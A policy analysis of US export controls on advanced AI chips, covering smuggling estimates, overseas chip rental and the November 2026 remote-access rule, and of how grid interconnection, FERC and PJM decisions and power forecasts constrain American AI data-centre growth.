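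The broadest instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or machines. Since every advanced chip factory uses American machines and most designers use American software, BIS can claim authority over nearly every advanced chip worldwide. It applies this reasoning to Chinese chips too, and warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's Ascend processors risked breaking American export controls (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

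BIS needs the Indonesian government's help to search a warehouse in Jakarta, but it can cut off a foreign company from future American supplies. That threat works well against TSMC, which cannot run its factories without American machines. It is much less effective against a small trading firm, because the owners can close it and open another. For chipmaking equipment, the US has preferred to work through allies. Its rule on foreign-made machines exempts the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls, so the effect on China depends partly on what the Dutch and Japanese governments decide.

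### Why equipment controls are slower and harder to undo

Export controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to reduce China's chip supply than controls on finished chips. If a machine would let a Chinese factory make 100,000 more AI chips a year after two years of installation and tuning, an ally's refusal to export it would have no effect on supply during those two years. China would then have 100,000 fewer chips each year, for a total of 500,000 by the end of the seventh year. A refusal to ship 500,000 finished chips would reduce its supply by the same number immediately.

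The two decisions differ just as much in how quickly they can be reversed. If the exporting governments change their minds at the end of the seventh year, the finished chips can arrive within weeks, but the machine will produce nothing until the tenth year. By then the factory's engineers will also have missed years of practice with it. The loss is smaller if Chinese toolmakers produce a substitute in the meantime, as opponents of the controls expect. Equipment controls can act quickly in one way, because a factory's existing machines need spare parts and maintenance, and cutting these off can reduce output within months.

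BIS can change its chip policy in a day. The H200 rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for trusted countries and companies, and would have controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of some AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters were due to comply with most of it from 15 May. On 13 May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026.

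Reversals like this also cause confusion. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, and once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still existed (Holland & Knight, 2026). More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

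### Chips that reach China through other countries

The largest recent estimate of illegal supply, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that is about a million H100-equivalents, and more if many of them are Nvidia's newer, more efficient Blackwell chips. The illegal supply would then be at least as large as everything BIS approved for China in 2026.

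SemiAnalysis reaches its figure partly by subtracting the number of GPUs that data centres outside China report having from the number that leave the countries where they are made. The difference is consistently large. Some of the missing chips are presumably in China, but others may be in warehouses, in transit or in data centres that do not report theirs. The calculation relies on private data that outsiders cannot check.

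The firm's public evidence comes from customs records. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The gap shows that many servers reach China indirectly, which is legal for most servers.

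To check whether the shipments contain AI chips, Nanos and colleagues calculate their average value per unit. For trade through Indonesia and Malaysia, it is $350,000 to $450,000, after a steep rise in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of the units must be AI servers, which each hold several expensive GPUs. This is good evidence, but the article overstates it by calling the statistics "infallible". Customs records give a category and a price but no chip model, and they do not distinguish smuggled servers from licensed ones. China's figures for Taiwanese goods may include some of Nvidia's legal H200 sales, because TSMC makes those chips in Taiwan. But legally sold H200s should not have come through Malaysia or Indonesia, because the licences cover only exports from the United States.

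The public records also account for only part of the total. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in them for 2026. Epoch AI puts the cost of computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, so $11 billion would buy about 0.4 GW, roughly a quarter of the estimate. The rest must come from earlier years and from routes these records do not show. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-export from the United States, but it publishes no figures for this.

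How well the control works depends on how many chips China would have bought without it, so even an exact count of smuggled chips would not be enough to measure its effect. Licence applications give a rough idea of that demand. Companies asked for 3.4 million chips in 2026, more than three times the SemiAnalysis estimate for all illegal supply to date. Applicants who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, but the figure suggests that smuggling meets only part of the demand.

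### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally use restricted chips as long as someone else owned them and they stayed outside China. BIS had issued an opinion in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore give remote use of chips to customers in countries where exporting those chips required a licence. The opinion mattered little in 2009, but by 2026 it allowed a company that could not buy one B200 to rent ten thousand.

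Rented chips never cross the Chinese border, so customs statistics don't record them, and the rental contracts are private. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, provides the best available evidence, though it is indirect. It estimates that shutting off smuggling, uncontrolled rental and H200 sales together would double the American lead in compute in 2027, which implies that the three sources would otherwise supply roughly half of Chinese firms' compute. The estimate does not give rentals' share of that half.

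The same company can be involved in both kinds of leak. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner that rents out computing power, came under investigation over possible diversion of chips to China. Chips in a Southeast Asian data centre may be there to serve Chinese customers, which was legal, or to be shipped on to China, which was not.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was the first rule to restrict chip rental. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or resells or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule does not control computing services themselves. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication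 and BIS will consider public comments afterwards.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the scores above gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

The B200s would fit into five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations of a recent frontier training run, so the limit rules out frontier training at a single site below the threshold. It restricts inference much less, because the same chips could produce about 750 chatbot replies a second even at a tenth of their peak speed.

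BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers" to stop customers from assembling a large cluster out of small pieces. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share work and data as one, and advises companies with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked. This test also restricts training more than inference, because training a large model requires close coordination between chips, while inference can be split among sites that serve different users.

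The licence requirement still applies after a data centre opens. Under the export regulations, a change in how someone uses an item counts as a transfer even if the item stays in the same building. An operator in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers therefore needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more than the threshold amount. The share of American parts in a foreign-made server makes no difference.

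BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products in online shops and videos on social media, because it sees less danger in them. This exception may be hard to police, since the same GPUs can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because selling to an American data centre is not an export. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

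Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can keep building data centres in Malaysia, but needs a licence to provide significant compute to Chinese customers there. BIS's repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule also restored older licence requirements for many other countries, including Gulf states where American companies plan large data centres.

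The foundry rules also became stricter, as 이 (2026) reports in the Korean technology newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. A chip can no longer qualify on its transistor count if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in China, in one of the other restricted groups or in one of the five added countries. Instead, BIS must have approved or authorised the designer. The aim is to stop Chinese-controlled firms from ordering AI chips through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia, but honest design firms in Singapore or Malaysia and their suppliers lose the same route. Six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS had approved to verify transistor counts are Korean, including Samsung.

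Companies have several dates to meet:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on their way |
| 31 December 2026 | Last day for chip designers to apply for approved status |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies must have a licence to continue |

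The December date comes from an extension BIS (2026) granted in April. Designers who apply by that date may count as authorised for a further 180 days. Under the rule, a data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS is relying on operators' need for more chips, since its own opinions had allowed their existing contracts. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may well challenge them.

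### First effects and the problem of enforcement

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told the companies that build servers with its chips to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told customers there that their orders would not arrive, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries Reuters's account of a Financial Times report. It was unclear whether the halt was permanent or would last only until Nvidia had worked out how to comply. Nanos and colleagues write that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks had suspended loans for such projects.

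These reactions show how fast a chip control can work when the seller is one large company with a lot to lose. Chinese developers may not have less compute yet, however, because existing rentals can continue until February.

How well the rule works after that depends on BIS, whose recent record is mixed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The reports also say the department delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months, although the Treasury Secretary and others were pressing it to act. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the case had become a public scandal. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of BIS,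 Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November rule, according to BIS's own announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS now has to enforce a policy that other parts of the government imposed on it. The politics could also shift again. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the rule appeared, but the board reinstated him on 23 November.

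The rule also places a heavy burden on data centres, foundries and exporters, which have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Whether they need a licence depends on what they know. A careful data-centre operator can check a tenant's corporate records but may not discover that the tenant resells its capacity. BIS has tried to involve foreign governments by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the American control system. Malaysia and Singapore have more to lose from such measures than a shell company does, and they can inspect buildings on their territory. The threat is less credible against a country whose cooperation the United States needs for other reasons.

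Congress is considering two bills that would write parts of this policy into law. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips, so it would no longer have to regulate rental through the sale of the hardware. That would largely settle the legal question that the 2009 opinion left open. The MATCH Act aims to align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. A future administration could replace the November rule as quickly as this one wrote it, but repealing either act would require a vote in Congress.

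## How electricity policy affects data-centre construction

A large data centre needs decisions from its county, state, utility and regional grid operator, and sometimes from a federal commission, before it can run at full power. No one in the federal government therefore has power over electricity comparable to BIS's power to stop a shipment of chips by refusing a single licence.

### From the first request to full power

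Suppose a company wants to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Ohio and asks the local utility for a connection. The utility and PJM, the regional grid operator, simulate how power would flow at peak demand with the new site added. If the site would overload a line or a transformer, engineers work out which upgrades the grid needs and what they would cost. The company can then withdraw or sign an agreement. If it signs, the utility begins the work. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes much the same sequence for every major American grid.

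The company also needs zoning approval, an air permit for its generators, and a contract under the utility's tariff. In the electricity industry a tariff is an approved set of prices and conditions of service, not an import tax. The times below are rough ranges for large sites.

| Step | Who decides | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | County or city | A few months to more than a year |
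| Grid study | Utility and regional operator | Several months to two years |
| New lines and substations | Utility, with state approval of major routes | One to five years, or longer for major lines |
| Large transformers | Manufacturers | Two to three years |
| Air permit | Usually a state agency, under federal law | Up to a year after a complete application |
| Price and contract | Utility, under a tariff approved by the state | Several months |
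| Switching on | Utility | Often in stages over a year or more |

Utilities seldom publish how long data centres wait for a grid connection. Records for power plants are better, and those waits matter because new demand eventually needs new supply. The median plant's wait for interconnection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. For interconnection agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34.2 months.

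Much of the queue consists of projects that nobody will build. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies of projects further back. The queue of data centres waiting to connect has the same problem. In October 2025, requests to connect data centres to the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 GW, while the highest demand that grid had ever met was 85.9 GW.

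Missing a deadline can delay a power project by more than a year. The nuclear company Oklo submitted a 750-megawatt project in Virginia to PJM on 27 April 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* recounts that PJM found six faults in the application in May and five more possible ones in June, including a failure to resubmit a report and a checklist. PJM removed the project from the study in August. Oklo complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which ruled in September that Oklo had not shown that PJM breached its tariff. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* for the trade publication Utility Dive, reports that Oklo expected to lose at least 18 months by missing that round of studies.

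The time to power runs from choosing a site to having electricity there. Speeding up one step may not shorten it, because many of the steps overlap. Suppose the Ohio site needs a 12-month study followed by 36 months of upgrades to the wider network. The company orders transformers for the site's own substation after the study, and they take 30 months to arrive. The building takes 24 months, and work on it can start at once. Grid power then arrives after 48 months, two years after the building is finished.

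| Change | Months until power | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 0 |
| County approves the building six months sooner | 48 | 0 |
| Study takes 6 months | 42 | 6 |
| Site may connect before the network upgrades are finished | 42 | 6 |
| The same, with transformers ordered on the first day | 30 | 18 |
| Gas turbines on site, ready when the building is | 24 | 24 |

The numbers will differ between sites, but the pattern is general. Shortening a study saves exactly the time cut from it. Permission to connect early is worth much more if the company has already risked money on the equipment.

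### Why no single federal decision is enough

FERC is an independent commission that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. In its June 2026 orders, it claimed exclusive authority over the terms on which large users get interstate transmission service, the studies behind that service and the cost of the network upgrades. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) reports that FERC left the states authority over the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell to retail customers, and the siting and construction of data centres. States also decide where most power plants and transmission lines can go.

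Regional operators such as PJM run the wholesale markets and plan the network, but utilities own the wires. An operator can propose a change to its tariff under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, and FERC then accepts or rejects it. FERC can also change a tariff on its own initiative under section 206, but it must first find the existing tariff unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC therefore spends much of its time judging proposals written by others.

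FERC has jurisdiction over six regional grid operators, but the main Texas grid is mostly outside its jurisdiction, and large parts of the Southeast and West have no regional operator. White & Case notes that the June orders apply only to the regional operators, though FERC kept its wider rulemaking open for possible action elsewhere.

An export rule forbids something, so exporters can comply by doing nothing, whereas connecting data centres to the grid faster requires people to build things. FERC can demand a quicker study, but it cannot make a county approve a substation or a factory deliver a transformer. The federal power closest to an export rule is the Energy Department's authority to order a power plant to stay available in an emergency. The department has used this authority to keep ageing coal plants open, which preserves existing supply but does not add to it.

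### The federal attempt to speed up connections

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to propose a rule to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The rule would set standard procedures for connecting large electricity users to the grid, including those that share a connection point with a power plant. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and agreed in April 2026 that the matter was urgent.

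On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to all six grid operators instead of writing a national rule: PJM, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool in the middle and east of the country, and the operators for California, New England and New York. FERC said the regions differed too much for a single solution. It had also concluded that an ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). FERC may have had a legal motive too, since analysts cited in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) said that separate orders protected it, for now, from lawsuits over how far its authority extends.

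Each operator had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. FERC wanted efficient applications and studies, protection for other customers against cost shifting, workable terms for data centres beside power plants, new services for users that can cut their demand, and joint study of power plants and large users near each other. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It also promised not to disrupt existing deals, so the reforms will have the least effect on projects already well advanced.

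FERC Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the commission would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them. He called this the commission's duty, not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

Demand in PJM was already growing faster than supply. FERC cites a forecast that PJM's peak demand will rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of the increase. In a separate order, FERC (2026) noted that PJM's auction for the year starting in mid-2027 secured 6.6 GW less capacity than its reliability standard requires.

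In August PJM proposed letting large new users connect without bringing new power supplies, provided they reduced their demand or switched to backup generators during shortages (*Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy*, 2026). A user could avoid this requirement by paying for enough new capacity. PJM would have divided the cuts among zones of its grid, leaving states and distribution companies to choose which customers to cut, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*.

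FERC rejected nearly all of PJM's large load interconnection plan on 9 October, accepting only the definition of a large user and a registry of such users. The commission found that parts of the plan appeared to lie outside its jurisdiction and that PJM had not shown the rest to be fair. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) describes the objections as intrusion on state authority and possible discrimination. The plan left the final choice of customers to the states, but this evidently did not resolve the objection about state authority, perhaps because PJM would still have obliged distribution companies to impose the new terms on retail customers.

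FERC had already rejected the main alternative in March, when it denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*). The monitor wanted large users to wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. PJM therefore has no queue that makes data centres wait for supply and no special authority to cut their power first in a shortage. FERC's October decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

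The operators filed their main reform proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study power plants and large users together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and clearer costs. If PJM kept to its timetable, a power plant could get from request to agreement up to 22 months faster than the 2023 median. Data centres would probably save less time, since they have not usually gone through the same queue.

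These are still proposals. More than 13 months after the Energy Department's request, PJM has a new definition and a registry but no new general procedure for connecting large users. By contrast, BIS's rule on H200 sales took effect the day it was published.

### Connecting before the upgrades are finished

Most large users want firm service, which the grid must be able to supply even at peak demand. A large data centre in PJM that wants full firm service would probably have to wait for every necessary grid upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A data centre can start sooner with non-firm service because the grid operator can interrupt its supply when power is short.

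In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer new services to data centres built beside power plants. One is a non-firm service that lasts until grid upgrades are complete. Another lets a site buy firm service for only part of its demand. In an example from Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*, a 1,000-megawatt data centre with 900 megawatts of its own generation buys 100 megawatts of firm service. The network then needs far less new equipment, but the data centre has to cut its demand if its own plant fails.

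The Southwest Power Pool has gone further. FERC approved the pool's separate study process for large users in January 2026 and a conditional service in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). Interim service would save a site like the one in Ohio six to 18 months, but no time if the missing equipment is the site's own substation.

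### The estimate that flexible demand could make room for 76 GW

Under a flexible-demand arrangement, a data centre cuts its grid use during peak hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that such cuts could make room for about 76 GW of new demand. Epoch AI cites this estimate in arguing that power shortages would delay American AI by months, not years.

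They began with the fact that grid companies build for a few extreme hours a year and have spare capacity in most others. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas that together account for about 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each grid could supply its highest past demand for the season at any hour. To this they added a constant new demand and calculated how often it would have to shrink to keep the total below that peak. In symbols, the share of the new users' energy lost to cuts is

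share cut = Σ max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

where D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new demand, P is the peak the grid can serve, and the sum runs over all 8,760 hours of the year.

Suppose a region's electricity demand peaks at 100 GW and exceeds 90 GW in only 100 hours a year, by 2.2 GW on average. Data centres could add 10 GW of demand, or 10% of the current peak, without the region building a power plant, if they cut their use in those hours to keep total demand within 100 GW. They would give up 2.2 × 100 = 220 gigawatt-hours a year out of a possible 87,600, which is 0.25%.

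Norris and colleagues did this for each of the 22 areas and got a total of 76 GW at a 0.25% cut, 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. A 0.25% cut is equivalent to a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. Most of the cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours, usually a couple of hours at a time.

At 1.5 kilowatts each, 76 GW could power about 50 million H100-equivalents. It is more than twice the 20 to 30 GW that Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need by late 2027. Idling 0.25% of the time would waste about $21 million a year at a site that costs $8.5 billion a year, and backup generators could avoid some of that loss. An owner should gladly accept that much idling to avoid a year's delay.

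There are good reasons to doubt that the country could get all 76 GW. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the transmission network. A region can have spare generation while the lines into a cluster of data centres are full. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, whereas two groups told FERC that PJM might host as much as 70% of future American data-centre development. Norris and colleagues found room for only about 18 GW in PJM, even with cuts of 0.5%, and data centres there are expected to add 30 GW by 2030.

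Another weakness is the assumption that the grid can always meet its past peak. Power plants shut down for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low, and some fail in winter storms, when demand is high. PJM did not secure enough capacity to meet its own standard for 2027, so part of the apparent spare capacity is already gone. Growth in other demand since 2024 has used up more of it.

Grid planners also have to be certain that the cuts will happen. A data centre can often pause training, but it has fewer options when it is serving customers in real time. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* argues that operators can move many AI tasks to another hour or place. Moving them to another site may help if that site has spare chips. Texas made some cuts compulsory with a 2025 law that requires new users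 of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in an emergency. Elsewhere, FERC's October decision means regional operators will have to rely more on voluntary contracts or state rules.

The 76 GW figure is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on what cuts of this size could make possible. Even a tenth of it would be 7.6 GW, and it takes much less time to set up contracts and control equipment than to build power plants.

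### On-site gas and bring-your-own generation

Developers who generate power on site do not have to wait for a grid connection. According to Works in Progress, xAI's Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid when it started up in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. The turbines were meant to become emergency backup once the grid connection was ready.

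Governments influence on-site gas generation mainly through air permits and approvals for gas pipelines. In the Ohio example, on-site gas saves two years, but only because the turbines and the permit are ready in time. Turbine makers have long backlogs. Howland (2026), in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*, reports that these backlogs have disrupted even a $2 billion gas plant in a PJM fast-track programme. The developer asked for permission to change the project, and PJM opposed the request as unfair to other developers. A faster air permit can therefore save a few months, but only for a company that already has its turbines.

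Bring-your-own-generation rules require or encourage large users to pay for new supply elsewhere on the grid. PJM's rejected plan would have measured that supply in "unforced capacity" (PJM, 2026). This measure discounts a plant's capacity for the times it is likely to be unavailable, so a gigawatt of solar panels counts for much less than a gigawatt of gas turbines. Such rules protect other customers from shortages, but they can delay power to a data centre if it has to wait for its plant to clear the grid-connection queue.

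A fast track for power plants makes these rules easier to satisfy. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* that in June 2026 FERC allowed PJM to consider up to ten requests a year for two years. Plants must have a capacity of at least 250 megawatts and be able to run within three years. PJM aims to review each request within 60 days. Based on the deposits listed in Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026), a 250-megawatt project has to put down $4.25 million, which should discourage speculation. If developers used all 20 places to build 250-megawatt plants, PJM would gain 5 GW. Larger plants would add more, but some projects will fail.

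### Permits, federal land and transmission lines

Faster permitting is the easiest reform to announce. It could save up to a year at sites where a permit is the last thing needed, but many sites would still be waiting for something else.

The federal government has more control over data-centre construction on its own land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Developers there can avoid some local zoning disputes, but they still need environmental reviews, equipment and either a grid connection or their own power plant. Together the four sites could host several gigawatts of data-centre capacity if each became as large as today's biggest campuses, though probably not within two years.

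New transmission lines could add many gigawatts of capacity, but a major line often takes ten years to plan, approve and build. Upgrading existing lines is quicker. FERC told the operators to consider alternative transmission technologies in their studies, such as wires that carry more current and devices that steer power away from crowded lines. These can sometimes add capacity within a year or two. But extra line capacity helps only if there is enough generation to use it. PJM's planning models show a generation shortfall of roughly 25 GW in the summer of 2034, according to OPSI (2026), the organisation of PJM's state regulators. A shortfall of about 3.5 GW remains even after planners add the queued projects through the second of PJM's transitional study rounds.

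### Who pays for the new grid

If a utility spends $500 million on lines for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. States try to prevent this with special tariffs for large users. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission required new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they are financially sound, and must pay a fee if they cancel.

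Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after a tariff required developers to pay for 85% of the electricity they requested, even if they used less. The tariff gave planners a much better idea of which projects were serious, though it created no new power. The commitment is far riskier for a speculator without a customer than for a developer that intends to run its chips day and night, which loses almost nothing by making it because power is a small part of its costs.

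FERC wants something similar for the transmission network. Under its June orders, operators would have to set a minimum financial contribution, based on the megawatts requested, that reduces what other users pay for the grid. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order still did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

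Households can start paying higher electricity prices before a data centre opens, because PJM's capacity auctions buy supply for forecast demand and a forecast of more data centres raises the price for everyone. In regions that pay generators only for the electricity they deliver, a forecast alone does not have that effect, according to ITIF. In its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM proposed not to buy capacity for new large users that don't bring their own supply, starting with the 2029–30 auction, but FERC rejected the framework behind this in October.

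These disputes can delay the power supply. PJM planned a special auction to buy new generating capacity, with offers due between 30 September and 21 October 2026. It said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). On 29 September FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, largely over how to divide the costs, and encouraged PJM to file a better version. PJM postponed the auction, and FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

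## How far electricity limits AI growth in the United States

FERC and PJM spent most of 2026 disputing how data centres should connect to the grid, while AI companies kept building. How much the delay in setting rules holds back American AI depends on how much power the industry needs and how easily companies can get it some other way.

### Forecasts of demand

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It expected a single frontier training run to use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, so a handful of American developers would together need 20–25 GW for training. Inference would need roughly as much again, or more. As a check, Anthropic cited a projection from the research organisation RAND that AI would need 117 GW worldwide in 2028. The United States accounts for almost half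 of the world's data-centre power use, so its share would also be more than 50 GW.

Epoch AI's projection of 20 to 30 GW by late 2027 is much lower, mostly because it is for an earlier date. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have been doubling roughly every year. At that rate, Epoch's range would reach 40 to 60 GW by late 2028.

Epoch AI expects American AI to need 30–80 GW in 2030 and uses 100 GW as a demanding test case. If demand doubled every year from late 2027, it would reach 160–240 GW by late 2030, so even the test case assumes that growth slows a lot. Cost might slow it, since Epoch notes that some estimates run to about 250 GW, which would cost $7.5 trillion at $30 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global, which counts data centres of every kind, put American capacity at 62 GW in March 2026 and projects 152 GW for 2030.

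### The case that power is the binding constraint

CSIS, which also published Cope's Watt's Law, makes a fuller argument about the grid in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025). The paper calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American compute. Part of its evidence is how developers behave. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market, wait up to seven years for power, and xAI rented truck-mounted gas generators in Memphis at a far higher unit cost than a large power plant's. CSIS also writes that the biggest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

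CSIS also argues that the United States has effectively no spare capacity at times of peak demand, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. The combined capacity of American power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but grid planners discount each plant's capacity to estimate how much they can rely on. PJM counts nuclear plants at 95% of their capacity, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. If a region replaces a 1 GW coal plant with 2 GW of solar, its official capacity rises by 1 GW, but the dependable supply from those plants falls from 0.84 GW to 0.26 GW. CSIS applied PJM's discounts to the whole country and found that dependable capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. It acknowledges that this method is rough because other regions use different discounts.

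Microsoft said in late 2025 that it lacked powered buildings for some of its chips. It also disclosed $80 billion of cloud orders that it could not fill because of power constraints, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh predicts that 50–60% of data-centre projects will miss the one- to two-year schedules companies hope for (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

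Most of these speakers have something to gain from the claim. Anthropic wanted faster federal permits, which would bring it compute sooner. Microsoft would prefer investors to blame unfilled orders on the grid rather than on its own planning. Marsh insures energy projects, and Introl sells services to data centres. CSIS has no obvious commercial stake, but it proposes new federal powers over electricity, which are easier to justify if electricity is the main limit. These interests don't make the claim false, and Microsoft's statement included the awkward admission that it had paid for chips it couldn't use. Anthropic argued that the executive branch could remove much of the limit without new laws.

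### Epoch AI's count of the available power

Epoch AI replied in December 2025 that American power supply has been flat for decades, but so has demand. Electricity prices after inflation have barely moved in 20 years, and they should have risen if builders had been failing to keep up with demand. The flat supply is therefore weak evidence that the country can't build more. CSIS's own history supports this, since American companies added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005.

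Epoch then added up what could be available by 2030:

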